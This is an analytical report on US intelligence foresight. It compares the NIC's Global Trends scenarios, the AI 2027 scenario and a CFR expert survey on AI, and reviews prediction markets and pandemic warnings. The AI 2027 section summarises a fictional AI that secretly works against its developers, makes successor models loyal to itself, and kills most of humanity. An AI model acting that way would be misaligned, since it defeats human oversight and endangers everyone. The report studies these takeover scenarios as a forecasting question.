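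In an invented example, an analyst starts an exercise by giving three mutually exclusive outcomes chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent. After reading a vivid story about each, she raises the figures to 60, 40 and 30, which total 130. Dividing each by 1.3 to bring the total back to 100 gives 46, 31 and 23 percent. Her probability for the least likely outcome has more than doubled, though she has learned no new facts.

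This supports the planners who fear that people will misuse numbers attached to stories. But the inflation happens even without the numbers, and leaving them out only prevents anyone from adding them up and noticing the error. The inflation may be useful when people have ignored a danger for lack of imagination, as many had with AI, but it adds just as much credibility to a false alarm.

Bobby W., who wanted less emphasis on prediction, still thought that listing scenarios without judging their relative probabilities would "only add to the confusion of policymakers". He cited a 1969 CIA review, which found that a good estimate on a complicated subject should present a few alternative futures, usually with some judgment of how likely each was. The NIC gave no such judgments, contrary to the advice the CIA had given itself half a century earlier.

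### What became of the agencies' prediction market

In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 30 cents, the traders as a group think the event has about a 30 percent chance. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon planned such a market on Middle Eastern politics. Two senators called it a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism", and the Pentagon promptly canceled it, according to Lawfare.

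The intelligence community tried again during the 2010s with a prediction market on a classified network. Only government analysts could take part, and they traded points instead of money. Thousands joined and several hundred traded regularly. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported that the market had been more accurate than the agencies' written reports. But the reports expressed likelihoods in words instead of numbers, so five analysts had to guess which probabilities the writers had in mind.

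*Too soon to tell* (2019), a reply from a Canadian defence research centre, disputes the finding. The five readers had also recorded their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's. The probabilities they read into the reports closely followed their own beliefs, so the test may have measured those beliefs more than the reports' accuracy. It is hard to show that numerical forecasts are more accurate than verbal ones when readers can interpret the wording differently.

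The agencies have never built a broader record of their accuracy, which might settle the question. According to *Assessing estimative accuracy* (2013), they had never systematically evaluated their estimates for accuracy, although they graded how well analysts followed the rules of tradecraft.

Sponsorship of the market ended by 2020. Two years later the NIC announced a new crowd-forecasting pilot, according to Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The centre blamed bureaucratic obstacles for the failure of earlier efforts. A later memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, urges ODNI to "resume" work on crowd forecasting, so the pilot had apparently not become a lasting programme.

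A public programme that began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, then moved to the University of Maryland and finally to the RAND Corporation, has also ended. Several thousand people submitted probabilities on questions about politics, technology and policy. The RAND Forecasting Initiative site is now a read-only archive. RAND researchers still promote the method. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose forecasting as a supplement to the agencies' existing methods, including scenario planning.

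### What the Senate's 2027 bill would bar

Commercial prediction markets have become a problem for the agencies. In 2026 prosecutors charged a US soldier with using classified information to bet on the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The soldier allegedly made more than $400,000 on Polymarket, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

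Section 615 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill responds to this kind of case. It would bar intelligence agency employees and contractors who hold a security clearance from taking part in a prediction market on any topic relating to nonpublic information their position gives them access to. The ban would continue to apply for two years after they leave. The Director of National Intelligence would have 45 days after enactment to issue a policy with penalties.

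The ban covers people who have access to the information, even if they don't use it. An analyst with access to secret reports on a Chinese AI laboratory could not bet on that laboratory's next model, even if she relied only on newspapers. She could still bet on a football match, unless she had inside information about it. The House committee's version is narrower in this respect. It would prohibit people from using nonpublic information to trade or using their position to manipulate a market.

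Neither version would stop the agencies from making numerical forecasts. The Senate bill defines a prediction market as a service that lets users make agreements, contracts, transactions or swaps over non-financial future events. A tournament like ACE, in which people submit probabilities, seems to fall outside that definition. An internal market that uses points might fall within it, but the bill makes an exception for whatever is "necessary to conduct authorized intelligence activities". A cautious agency lawyer might still want written confirmation that the exception applies before letting anyone revive the old market.

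On 19 November 2026 the full Senate passed a separate bill, the DEATH BETS Act, which still needs the House's approval. *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported that the bill would ban regulated exchanges from offering contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or a person's death. If it became law, the agencies would lose a public source of odds on some of the events they watch most closely, though markets on when an AI system will reach a given milestone could continue.

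## World politics or technology as the driver: the 2040 scenarios and two AI scenarios

Global Trends 2040 devotes twelve pages to technology. On the next page, the National Intelligence Council (NIC) writes that population, environment, economics and technology are "setting the stage", but that the next 20 years "will be written primarily by the choices made" in societies, in states and between states. This is the best evidence that the NIC followed the fourth norm and treated world politics as the main driver of change.

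The norm had its largest effect on the scenarios. Two later exercises started from AI instead. AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a story by a small group of forecasters about AI overtaking humans. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank whose members include many foreign policy specialists, surveyed experts on how AI would affect the world order by 2035.

### How the NIC built five scenarios

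The Strategic Futures Group began with forces that the National Intelligence Council calls "somewhat knowable". It projected, for example, that the world would have about 9.2 billion people in 2040. It then considered how people would respond. It expected societies to fragment, governments to fall further behind what their citizens demanded, and the rivalry between the United States and China to set the limits within which other countries acted. To separate one future from another, the group chose three questions:

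1. How severe are the "looming global challenges"? These are problems that cross borders, such as climate change, disease, financial crises and disruption from new technology.
2. How do states and nonstate actors engage in the world? They may cooperate, compete or cut themselves off, and the leaders may be governments, companies or popular movements.
3. What do states prioritise? In one scenario it is economic growth, in another self-sufficiency and defence.

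The first question could have brought an AI disaster into the scenarios, since the NIC counted technological disruption among the global challenges. But none of the three questions is about how capable technology will become.

| Scenario | What sends the world this way | Part that technology plays |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Open societies work together on research, while repression holds back China and Russia | Ten years of breakthroughs bring an economic boom, which pays for better government |
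| A World Adrift | Debt and political deadlock weaken the democracies, and China gains influence without taking the lead | Other costs crowd out research, and technology "fails to provide solutions" |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China restore trade but compete for influence | Clean energy and carbon capture slow emissions, and leaders use this progress as a reason to put off hard choices |
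| Separate Silos | Job losses, trade disputes and security fears split the world into closed blocs | AI, energy technology and 3D printing keep the blocs going, but innovation withers without foreign talent |
| Tragedy and Mobilization | A global famine brings down governments and starts a mass movement | States and companies invest in food, climate and health technology after the disaster |

In nearly all of these scenarios, politics determines what happens to technology. Democracies innovate because they are open, and closed blocs stop innovating for lack of that openness. Technology has large political effects only in Renaissance of Democracies, and even there the breakthroughs start with institutions that learned to cooperate during the Covid pandemic. No scenario includes an invention that surprises governments and forces them to change course.

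The NIC mentioned AI three times in the five scenarios, each time in a list with other technologies. In the scenario "Renaissance of Democracies", America and its allies lead the world in AI by the mid-2030s, but the NIC doesn't describe what the AI can do.

Global Trends 2040 gives dates for imaginary political events but not for any advance in AI's abilities. In its scenarios, China completes a crackdown on Hong Kong in 2022, the G7 meets in Canada in 2031, and Green parties sweep several European elections between 2034 and 2036. The report is also less strict about American affairs than the custom on domestic politics would suggest. In Tragedy and Mobilization, rumours about bread shortages set off three days of violence in Philadelphia that kill thousands of people. However, no American president or party makes a decision in any of the scenarios.

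### The passage on runaway AI

The National Intelligence Council ends the technology chapter with a paragraph that lists runaway AI among the existential risks. It calls these risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning man-made, and recommends identifying and planning for such dangers to gain "some resilience to exogenous shocks".

An exogenous shock comes from outside the system, like an asteroid strike. The term fits runaway AI poorly, because companies would have to build it first, and governments could regulate those companies. An official who thinks of the danger as exogenous will plan to survive it but may not think to prevent it.

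The passage had no effect on the scenarios, none of which includes runaway AI or any of the other dangers it names. The only event in the scenarios that the NIC calls an "existential threat" is the famine, which leads to new international institutions and an unlikely partnership between European progressives and the Chinese Communist Party. The famine scenario shows that the NIC was able to build a future around a catastrophe.

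They also had most of the material for a scenario about AI. Elsewhere in the report they wrote that AI's opaque decisions could have unexpected outcomes, that its use in war could cause unintended escalation, and that countries might agree on limits only after a crisis had shown the risks. Together, these points make a plausible story in which a military AI system turns a border incident into a war in the 2030s, and the survivors negotiate a treaty. That story would fit the NIC's three questions without any change. The design therefore did not exclude AI, but it let the authors finish all five scenarios without having to consider how far AI might advance.

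### Why politics came first

Staffing is one likely reason. Many of the NIC's senior officers cover a region, most of the scholars in the project's workshops specialised in international relations, and the report closes with projections for nine regions. People with that background tend to focus on the choices of states. This is only an inference from how the council works, and the council also had specialists in other subjects.

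The readers probably mattered more. Officials drafting a national security strategy can change an alliance or a tariff, so they can act on a scenario about trade blocs. In early 2021 the speed of AI research may not have seemed to be their responsibility, though by late 2022 the US government was restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China.

The people who knew most about AI also worked outside government. The NIC chose which technologies to discuss after consulting "technology leaders", but could not easily check what they said. Companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate some results and hide others.

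It is also difficult to predict when inventions will arrive. The NIC wrote that timelines for technology "remain uncertain" and that the path from basic science to a transformative application is hard to see. Population is much easier to project, because nearly everyone who will be an adult in 2040 was born before the report came out or soon afterwards. Even so, the NIC had only moderate confidence in its population projections.

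The forecasts of two people who later wrote AI 2027 show how hard it was to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces their median dates, by which each thought there was a 50 percent chance of AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. Eli Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. An NIC analyst who had consulted both men while finishing Global Trends 2040 would have heard dates about 30 years apart, one of them well inside the period the report covered.

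This is a good reason not to print a single date but a weak reason to leave the question out, because the NIC could have reported the disagreement. It also extrapolated other technologies when it had a trend to work with, projecting 64 billion connected devices by 2025, up from 10 billion in 2018, and possibly trillions by 2040.

In August 2021, five months after the date on the NIC's report, Kokotajlo published a scenario with dated predictions about AI. He got many things wrong, but he foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that improve their answers by reasoning step by step, all more than a year before ChatGPT. People remember his scenario partly because it did well, and nobody has counted the ones that did badly. Still, it shows that someone could make useful dated forecasts about AI using public information from 2021.

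Scenario writers also have to limit how many questions they ask. Three questions with two answers each allow eight combinations, and a fourth question raises that to 16. The NIC had room for five stories, so adding a question about AI might have meant dropping a question about something else.

"Nonstate World", one of the four alternative worlds in the earlier 2012 edition, begins with new technologies that allow companies, charities, cities and rich individuals to take the lead on global problems. The NIC's readers and staffing therefore did not rule out a scenario driven by technology. But technology matters in that world because it changes who holds power, and the scenario does not consider machines that might act against everyone's wishes.

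### AI 2027

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, technology moves first and governments react. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full time. Romeo Dean helped part time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

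The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain:

- In early 2026, AI assistants help OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 percent faster than it could without them.
- In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the company's best model. The President authorises cyberattacks in return, which do little damage.
- In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better than any human being, and runs 200,000 copies of it. The copies speed up the research that produces their successors.
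- Later in 2027, researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, and someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

In the first ending, they keep racing. The AI makes its successors loyal to itself, spreads through government and industry, and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. In the second ending, the company pauses for a few months, adopts a safer design and, with a good deal of luck, keeps control.

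AI 2027 depicts American politics throughout. Officials give the President a memo with options up to nationalising OpenBrain, and technology executives talk him out of nationalisation. Ten thousand people protest in Washington. An NIC analyst could hardly have written these scenes about a sitting administration.

AI 2027's title suggests more certainty than its authors had. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. If 2027 has a 15 percent chance and every other year has less, it is the most likely year, even though there is an 85 percent chance that AGI does not arrive then. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began. When it moved later, they mostly kept the story's dates because changing them would have required extensive rewriting. A detailed scenario can therefore lag behind its authors' beliefs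 by the time it is published.

Lifland described another difficulty in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview by Filan (2026). If a wild event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any given month leaves it out. But over three years, the event has about a two in three chance of happening at least once (1 − 0.97³⁶). A scenario made only of likely steps is therefore too calm. Lifland thought his team should perhaps have included more strange events. The same reasoning applies to the three NIC scenarios in which the world's problems grow only gradually.

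### How the authors revised it

The dates moved later and then earlier. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was the start of 2035. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his date for a separate milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that its developer would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

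Its simplest method for estimating when the automated coder will arrive uses three numbers, and Kokotajlo gave his median estimate for each. He estimated that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies about twice as fast, a gain of 100%, and that this gain doubles every five months. He also estimated that a company could do without its engineers once AI made coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which counted from August 2026 gives the spring of 2028.

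The date depends heavily on the inputs. It moves to early 2030 if the gain doubles every ten months, and to about the same time if AI speeds up coding by only 4 percent today, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure. Some of the evidence comes from surveys of AI companies' employees, who probably overestimate how much the tools help them. Two other methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters admitted that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

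They also clarified that their dates are now conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. An intelligence analyst could therefore make the same calculation without predicting what Congress or the President will do.

AI 2027 gives dates for its events, so its authors can check their forecasts. In August they estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in the scenario. They had predicted that China's best developer would be about six months behind America's, and a recent analysis found a gap of about seven. They had also expected China's leaders to begin nationalising AI research in mid-2026, which had apparently not happened by August. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion. In this small sample, their forecasts about technology were more accurate than their forecasts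 about politics.

### What readers did with one date

AI 2027 reached a large audience. Lifland said that the response was bigger than he had expected and that many critics still thought the scenario worth reading. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and few warnings from outside government reach Congress in this way.

But many readers focused on the year. When the team published its new model, several newspapers reported that a leading expert had postponed the end of humanity. As the AI Futures Project complained, the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. Lifland partly blamed the title. The team had also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, hoping people would debate several detailed futures, but he was disappointed with the entries.

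This bears out the scenario planners' fear that people will treat one vivid story as a forecast. The second ending was partly meant to prevent that. Lifland told Filan that with only one ending, people might have thought the authors were more confident than they were. But both endings share the same history up to late 2027, so they give only one date for the arrival of superhuman AI.

### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

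Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, surveys many people's opinions instead of telling one story. Brandt and Segal recruited respondents by email from CFR's members and a network of foreign policy institutes. They received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, of which 237 covered every section. Of the respondents who described themselves, 84 percent lived in North America and 41 percent were 65 or older. Nearly three quarters said they were familiar with international relations or knew it deeply, while 39 percent said the same of the technical side of AI.

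Respondents placed the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. One ran from two or three actors able to build the most advanced AI to dozens of them. The other ran from common rules with enforcement in all major countries to a separate system in each. Together the scales give four worlds, which CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire, names as follows:

| | Few can build frontier AI | Many can build it |
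|---|---|---|
| **Common rules** | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |
| **Fragmented rules** | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |

More than 80 percent of respondents expected rules to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Opinion was split on who would be able to build frontier AI, with 46 percent expecting a few actors and 54 percent expecting many. Only a tenth chose a score near the middle. Brandt and Segal reported this split. A drafting committee looking for a compromise would have produced something quite misleading, because the average of these answers describes a world that hardly anyone expects.

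The narrow majority who expected many groups to build AI depends on the oldest respondents. Only 32 percent of those aged 65 or more expected AI to stay in few hands, against 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64. Without the oldest group, about 57 percent would have expected it to stay in few hands, so a different mailing list could have produced the opposite majority.

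Respondents also judged how seven events would change their estimates if they happened within three years. More than 70 percent thought that a serious AI accident would lead to more coherent rules. More than 65 percent thought that the release of an open model as good as the best private ones would spread the technology. Just over half expected a conflict between the United States and China both to concentrate AI and to fragment its governance. An official could watch for these events, though the answers are opinions about their effects and don't indicate how likely the events are.

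The axes of CFR's AI survey are political. They cover who has AI and who makes the rules. CFR did not ask how capable AI would be in 2035, and it told respondents to treat the frontier as "a moving target", meaning whatever the best systems could do at the time. Someone who expected machines smarter than any human could therefore give the same answers as someone who expected slightly better chatbots.

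Foreign policy and security specialists have views on AI capability when asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected systems resembling AGI within a few years. Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the institute called this perhaps the survey's most important finding.

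### The three exercises compared

| | National Intelligence Council, Global Trends 2040 | AI Futures Project, AI 2027 | Brandt and Segal, CFR survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Government analysts, after wide consultation | Five named people, with comments from over 100 | CFR staff, with 362 respondents |
| Dates | Political events up to 2040, but no advance in AI's abilities | Mostly month by month in 2027, ending in 2030 | A single year, 2035 |
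| Probabilities | None for the scenarios | None for the whole story, but separate odds for AI milestones | None for the four worlds; respondents rated their own confidence |
| US politics | A few events, with no presidential decisions | Central to the plot | Questions on protests, nationalising a laboratory, and institutions in general |
| Signs to watch for | No list, though some dated events could serve | Computing power, revenue, coding speed and others, which the authors check | Seven events and their expected effects |

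AI 2027 comes closest to a usable warning because it names a danger, suggests when it may come and offers measurements to check along the way. It can also be wrong in the most ways. Lifland put the chance that the AI would develop the specific goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and those goals are only one of many details. The five people who wrote it know each other well and may share the same mistakes. A government that planned only for their plot would be poorly prepared for a slower advance or for a disaster that began in another country. The NIC had good reason not to endorse a single story like this.

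Global Trends 2040, by contrast, has five scenarios that cover a wide range of politics but a narrow range of technology. A strategy that works in all five should survive many political surprises. But if AI advances much faster than in any of them, all five will be wrong at once, and a planner who has tested a strategy against them may be too confident in it.

The survey's great advantage is that it keeps disagreement visible. Its answers are shallow, however, since CFR told respondents that the whole questionnaire would take about 10 to 12 minutes. Its percentages are also easy to misread. The 54 percent figure is the share of respondents who expect AI to spread, not the probability that it will. That share could be much the same if every respondent thought the odds were only slightly better or worse than even.

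### Why politics may be the right axis after all

The NIC can reply that a technology's effects depend on what people do with it. People might use the same AI system to cure diseases in one country, help the police watch dissidents in another and start a war between the two countries. Officials also need scenarios about things they can influence, and they have more influence over treaties and trade than over what machine learning makes possible.

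AI 2027 starts from the technology, but it supports this reply because its writers found world politics the hardest obstacle to a good outcome. Its two endings begin with the same technology and diverge at a vote on whether to race or slow down. The writers tried for some time to write a better ending, in which the world paused long enough to be confident of making AI safe. Lifland told Filan that they failed because the geopolitical assumptions it needed did not seem realistic.

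Similarly, when Brandt and Segal asked the CFR respondents what would most likely lead to a binding international agreement on AI, the most common answer was a deal between the United States and China. Expertise in regions and diplomacy would be valuable for judging whether such a deal is possible.

But the vote in AI 2027 matters so much only because the AI systems are about to become more capable than the people who built them. If they were only slightly better chatbots, the same committee could delay for a year, or decide badly and correct the mistake later. The technology's capability determines how much time politicians have and how much harm a mistake does. The NIC's reply is therefore a strong argument for including politics, but it does not justify leaving out capability.

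The NIC could have included both by using two axes, one running from AI that helps with particular tasks to AI that outperforms people at most of them, and the other from cooperation between the great powers to rivalry. That would have given four scenarios, one fewer than the NIC wrote. The report would have lost some of its detail on trade, famine and democracy, which is a real drawback in a report about the whole world. Whether the change seemed worthwhile in 2021 would have depended on how likely the authors thought the more capable AI was. They would probably have thought it rather unlikely, since language models later arrived faster than they expected.

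## A warning that came true: pandemics in Global Trends

Eleven years before Covid-19 appeared, the NIC gave a full page of Global Trends to a new respiratory disease that might start in China and spread around the world. Defenders of the series often cite this warning. Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, lists pandemics first among the examples of foresight in his National Interest article *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. The NIC wrote about pandemics under the same norms as every other subject, so if those norms prevent useful warning, the damage should be visible in its work on pandemics too.

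### The passages of 2008 and 2017

The 2008 passage is a one-page box, separate from that edition's four main scenarios. Shorenstein APARC's *APARC Fellow Thomas Fingar on the U.S. Intelligence Report* reprints much of it. The NIC imagined a "novel, highly transmissible, and virulent human respiratory illness" for which the world had no adequate countermeasures. Bird flu was a likely candidate, but the NIC also named the coronavirus behind SARS, a disease that had spread from China a few years earlier. The story then runs as follows:

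1. The disease probably starts where people live crowded together and close to animals, "such as many areas of China and Southeast Asia".
2. The country of origin monitors health poorly, and weeks may pass before laboratories confirm what the disease is.
3. Travellers with mild symptoms or none carry it to other continents, despite limits on travel.
4. New waves come every few months, and people have no vaccine and almost no immunity.
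5. In the worst case, tens of millions of Americans and hundreds of millions of people elsewhere die.

The 2017 edition devotes one sentence to a pandemic. An imaginary economist in the "Islands" scenario looks back on two decades of slow growth and closing borders, and lists nine causes. The last is that "the global pandemic of 2023 dramatically reduced global travel", which slowed trade and lowered productivity. The National Intelligence Council didn't describe the disease, its origin or its death toll. Its box on the scenario's implications covers research, education, taxes and immigration, but not disease.

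### How close they came

The 2008 edition was right about where the disease would start and how it would spread. Covid-19 first appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan. According to *Warnings Unheeded, Again* (Dahl, 2020), a study of the pandemic as an intelligence failure, bureaucracy and fear of upsetting Beijing blocked disease reporting for the first weeks. People without symptoms carried the virus abroad, and travel limits did not contain it.

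The worst-case toll of 200 million deaths was far too high. Countries had reported over 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization by April 2024, as Ikani notes. Official counts miss many deaths, but even three times that number would be about a tenth of the worst case. Vaccines also arrived within about a year. The NIC had hedged on both points by calling the toll a worst case and mentioning in a footnote that a vaccine breakthrough could reduce the risk.

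The first pandemic after the report was the fairly mild one of 2009, caused by a new flu virus that appeared in Mexico and the United States five months after publication. It did not start in Asia and came nowhere near the worst case. The 2008 page described a type of event, and of the two pandemics that followed, only Covid-19 fitted it well.

Luck also played some part in the pandemic warning's reputation, because a report that describes dozens of possible developments will get some of them right. When ODNI (2008) announced the edition, it didn't include the pandemic among the projections it highlighted. One that it did include was that organised crime might effectively take over a government in Eastern or Central Europe.

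As warnings, the two passages score unevenly on the yardstick used for the rest of the series:

| Part of a useful warning | 2008 edition | 2017 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Names the event | Yes, in detail | Barely: "the global pandemic" |
| Gives odds or timing | No odds; only "if a pandemic disease emerges by 2025" | No odds; 2023 is a date in a story |
| Lists signs to watch for | In part: likely regions and pathogens, but no sign that the risk is rising | No |
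| Reaches someone able to act | Policy planners read it, but it gives no office a task | Published for a new administration, but it gives no office a task |

The missing odds are harder to excuse here than in a story about world politics, because anyone could have roughly estimated the chance of a pandemic. Flu pandemics began in 1918, 1957 and 1968. Three in a century is about 3 percent a year, so the chance of at least one in the 17 years from 2008 to 2025 was 1 − 0.97¹⁷, or about 40 percent. Only the 1918 pandemic was a catastrophe on a comparable scale, and one of those per century gives about 16 percent. Three cases are a tiny sample, but both figures are above 10 percent, the point at which preparing became worthwhile for the official in the earlier example. In ODNI's later table, they would be labeled "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which sound more comforting than the numbers.

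Consensus drafting does not seem to have been the obstacle. In January 2000 the NIC issued a coordinated National Intelligence Estimate on infectious disease. According to The Cipher Brief's *Pandemics Warning and the Intelligence Community*, the estimate cited epidemiologists who considered the risk of a killer flu pandemic "high" and thought the only question was when it would come. That is a bolder statement about likelihood than the NIC published under its own name eight years later.

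Code and Dagger's *When US Intel Predicted a Future 2020, 'Pandemic' Got Short Rift* recounts that in the 2004 edition of Global Trends, the NIC reported that some experts thought a new pandemic was "only a matter of time", but added that the response to SARS showed the world was getting better at containing disease. For the 2012 edition, the NIC held a workshop with the Atlantic Council on how likely a major pandemic was within two decades. In the published report, it listed a severe pandemic among its "black swans", or rare shocks, and wrote that nobody could predict when or where one would start, according to Defense Media Network's *What are Black Swans?* This was true but didn't answer the workshop's question, because the NIC could have estimated the likelihood of a pandemic without knowing when or where one would start.

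### The NIC's own verdict

In *The COVID-19 Factor*, part of the 2021 edition of *Global Trends*, the National Intelligence Council wrote that earlier editions had forecast the potential for new diseases and "even imagined scenarios with a pandemic", but that "we lacked a full picture of the breadth and depth of its disruptive potential".

The 2008 edition had imagined far more deaths than Covid-19 caused, but most of what the NIC missed was other kinds of damage. It later listed partisan fights over how to respond, distrust of health authorities, women leaving paid work to look after dependants, rising public debt, and setbacks in fighting malaria and measles. It called the second- and third-order effects "unanticipated". Before the 2012 edition, outside reviewers had asked the NIC to do more work on such effects.

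The custom of not assessing US domestic politics probably explains part of the gap. Thomas Fingar, then the NIC's chairman, told reporters at the launch of the 2008 edition that "we don't look at the United States" (National Intelligence Council, *Press Briefing*, 2008). His team had partly got around this by asking foreigners what they expected America to do. On the pandemic page, though, the NIC counted American deaths without considering whether Washington, the states or the public might respond badly. It could have asked, without forecasting any election, what would happen if governors and the White House disagreed about closing schools.

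### Whether anyone prepared because of them

Mathew Burrows, the 2008 edition's principal author, thinks people read the reports but nothing obliged them to act. In the Atlantic Council's *US policymakers knew a pandemic was coming*, he wrote that planners at the State Department, the Pentagon and the National Security Council used the series "religiously". But no mechanism connected foresight to policy, and before the outbreak the US government cut its disease control programme in China to three American experts and a handful of local staff. Burrows is not a neutral judge, since he admitted to "grim satisfaction in feeling vindicated".

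Fingar's university, Stanford, introduced its interview with him by mentioning "the government action" that the report had spurred, but the written introduction doesn't name any. One programme, PREDICT, fits the dates. The government started it in 2009 to search the world for animal viruses that could infect people. But officials were already worried about pandemics before the 2008 edition. In Senate testimony titled *Responding to the Threat of Global, Virulent Influenza* (2005), a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed "a marked increase" in concern and action over flu, in Washington and abroad. SARS and bird flu are more likely causes of PREDICT than one page in a report about the world in 2025. There is no good evidence that either passage started or saved any programme.

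The NIC did little to draw attention to pandemics. Neither Fingar nor Burrows mentioned them in his opening remarks at the 2008 launch. Fingar described the edition's four scenarios as "more for fun" than for teaching, and added, "We're not recommending policy; we're not laying out options." Not recommending policy is Sherman Kent's ideal, but it has a drawback here, because when a danger belongs to no particular office, each office can easily leave it to another. Still, an analyst can point out which office is responsible for disease surveillance without telling it what to do.

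Others gave warnings that were harder to overlook than those in Global Trends. Before Covid-19, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an international panel, warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, according to The Week's *A world at risk*. Outgoing Obama officials took their Trump successors through an exercise on a flu pandemic, and in October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and its partners held one on a new coronavirus. Exercises require participants to make decisions, which a report can't do, but the United States was still unprepared.

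### Weak warnings or inattentive leaders

One explanation is that officials easily ignore a warning when it comes without a probability, signs to watch for or someone responsible for acting on it. Dahl argues that general warnings are never enough, because leaders need specific and credible information before they can decide where to act. In January 2019 the Director of National Intelligence told Congress that the country remained vulnerable to a pandemic, but he warned about cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change in the same testimony. Burrows conceded a similar point when he compared people in his profession to the boy who calls "fire" too often.

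Another explanation is that leaders neglect rare dangers however well analysts describe them. The nearest thing to a test of this came on 24 January 2020, when the National Center for Medical Intelligence, which tracks diseases for the Pentagon, judged that the new virus had "a roughly even chance" of becoming a global pandemic within four months, according to the House Intelligence Committee. The warning included an event, odds and a deadline, and the virus became a pandemic more than two months before that deadline. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, seven weeks after the warning.

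Even so, this is not a clean test. The day before the centre published its judgment, Trump's intelligence briefer had told him that the virus did not appear very deadly, Dahl writes. Even odds that the virus would spread were of limited use without an estimate of severity. But on 7 February, five weeks before he declared the emergency, Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than flu. He may have learned this from China's president and not from his own agencies. His administration had meanwhile barred most foreign travellers coming from China, and travel limits were the one measure that the NIC had predicted in 2008 would fail.

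Dahl points out that many other countries and American states also reacted late, so Trump alone does not explain the slow response. In Federal News Network's *Did the Intelligence Community see this pandemic coming?*, Paul Miller, a professor at Georgetown University, counted more than a decade of warnings under three administrations. He also described a case in which officials did act. The government tried to build up a reserve of ventilators but failed because of bureaucratic and commercial obstacles, which a better-written warning would not have removed.

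The period since Covid-19 is more telling, because leaders no longer need analysts to tell them that pandemics happen. In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board found that preparedness was still not keeping up with the risk, according to The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of worse pandemic* (2026). In GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, one of the board's chairs said that "the world does not lack solutions". The board's mandate ends this year. The intelligence agencies have also continued to warn about pandemics. ODNI's *Dynamics Shaping Global Health Security In the Next Decade* (2023), a National Intelligence Estimate, forecast strained health systems and weakening international cooperation on health until 2033.

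So leaders' inattention seems to explain more of the failure than weak drafting does. Leaders did act after SARS and bird flu, but then their interest faded. Odds and a named owner might have helped most once it had faded and someone had to defend a budget. PREDICT lost its funding in September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the new disease. An official who could cite a 40 percent chance of a pandemic over 17 years would have had a better argument for keeping the funding than one who could only call a pandemic possible, though even that might not have been enough.

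### Where the comparison with AI fails

Pandemics had happened before, and the NIC drew most of its 2008 scenario from the 1918 flu and SARS. Epidemiologists broadly agreed on the danger, and governments knew which precautions to fund, such as surveillance, stockpiles and vaccine research. For transformative AI, the NIC would have had to invent the course of events and choose between experts whose predicted dates were decades apart, and there was no standard list of precautions.

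The 2017 edition anticipated some dangers of AI by extending what its writers already knew. In the same list as the pandemic, the imaginary economist recalls that AI and automation "disrupted more industries than economists expected". In another scenario, "Orbits", AI systems advising military commanders misread signals during a crisis between India and Pakistan, leading to the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The National Intelligence Council published this scenario four years before the 2021 edition, whose scenarios contain nothing like it. But in both 2017 passages AI aggravates a familiar problem, unemployment or war, and neither includes machines that can do most of what people do.

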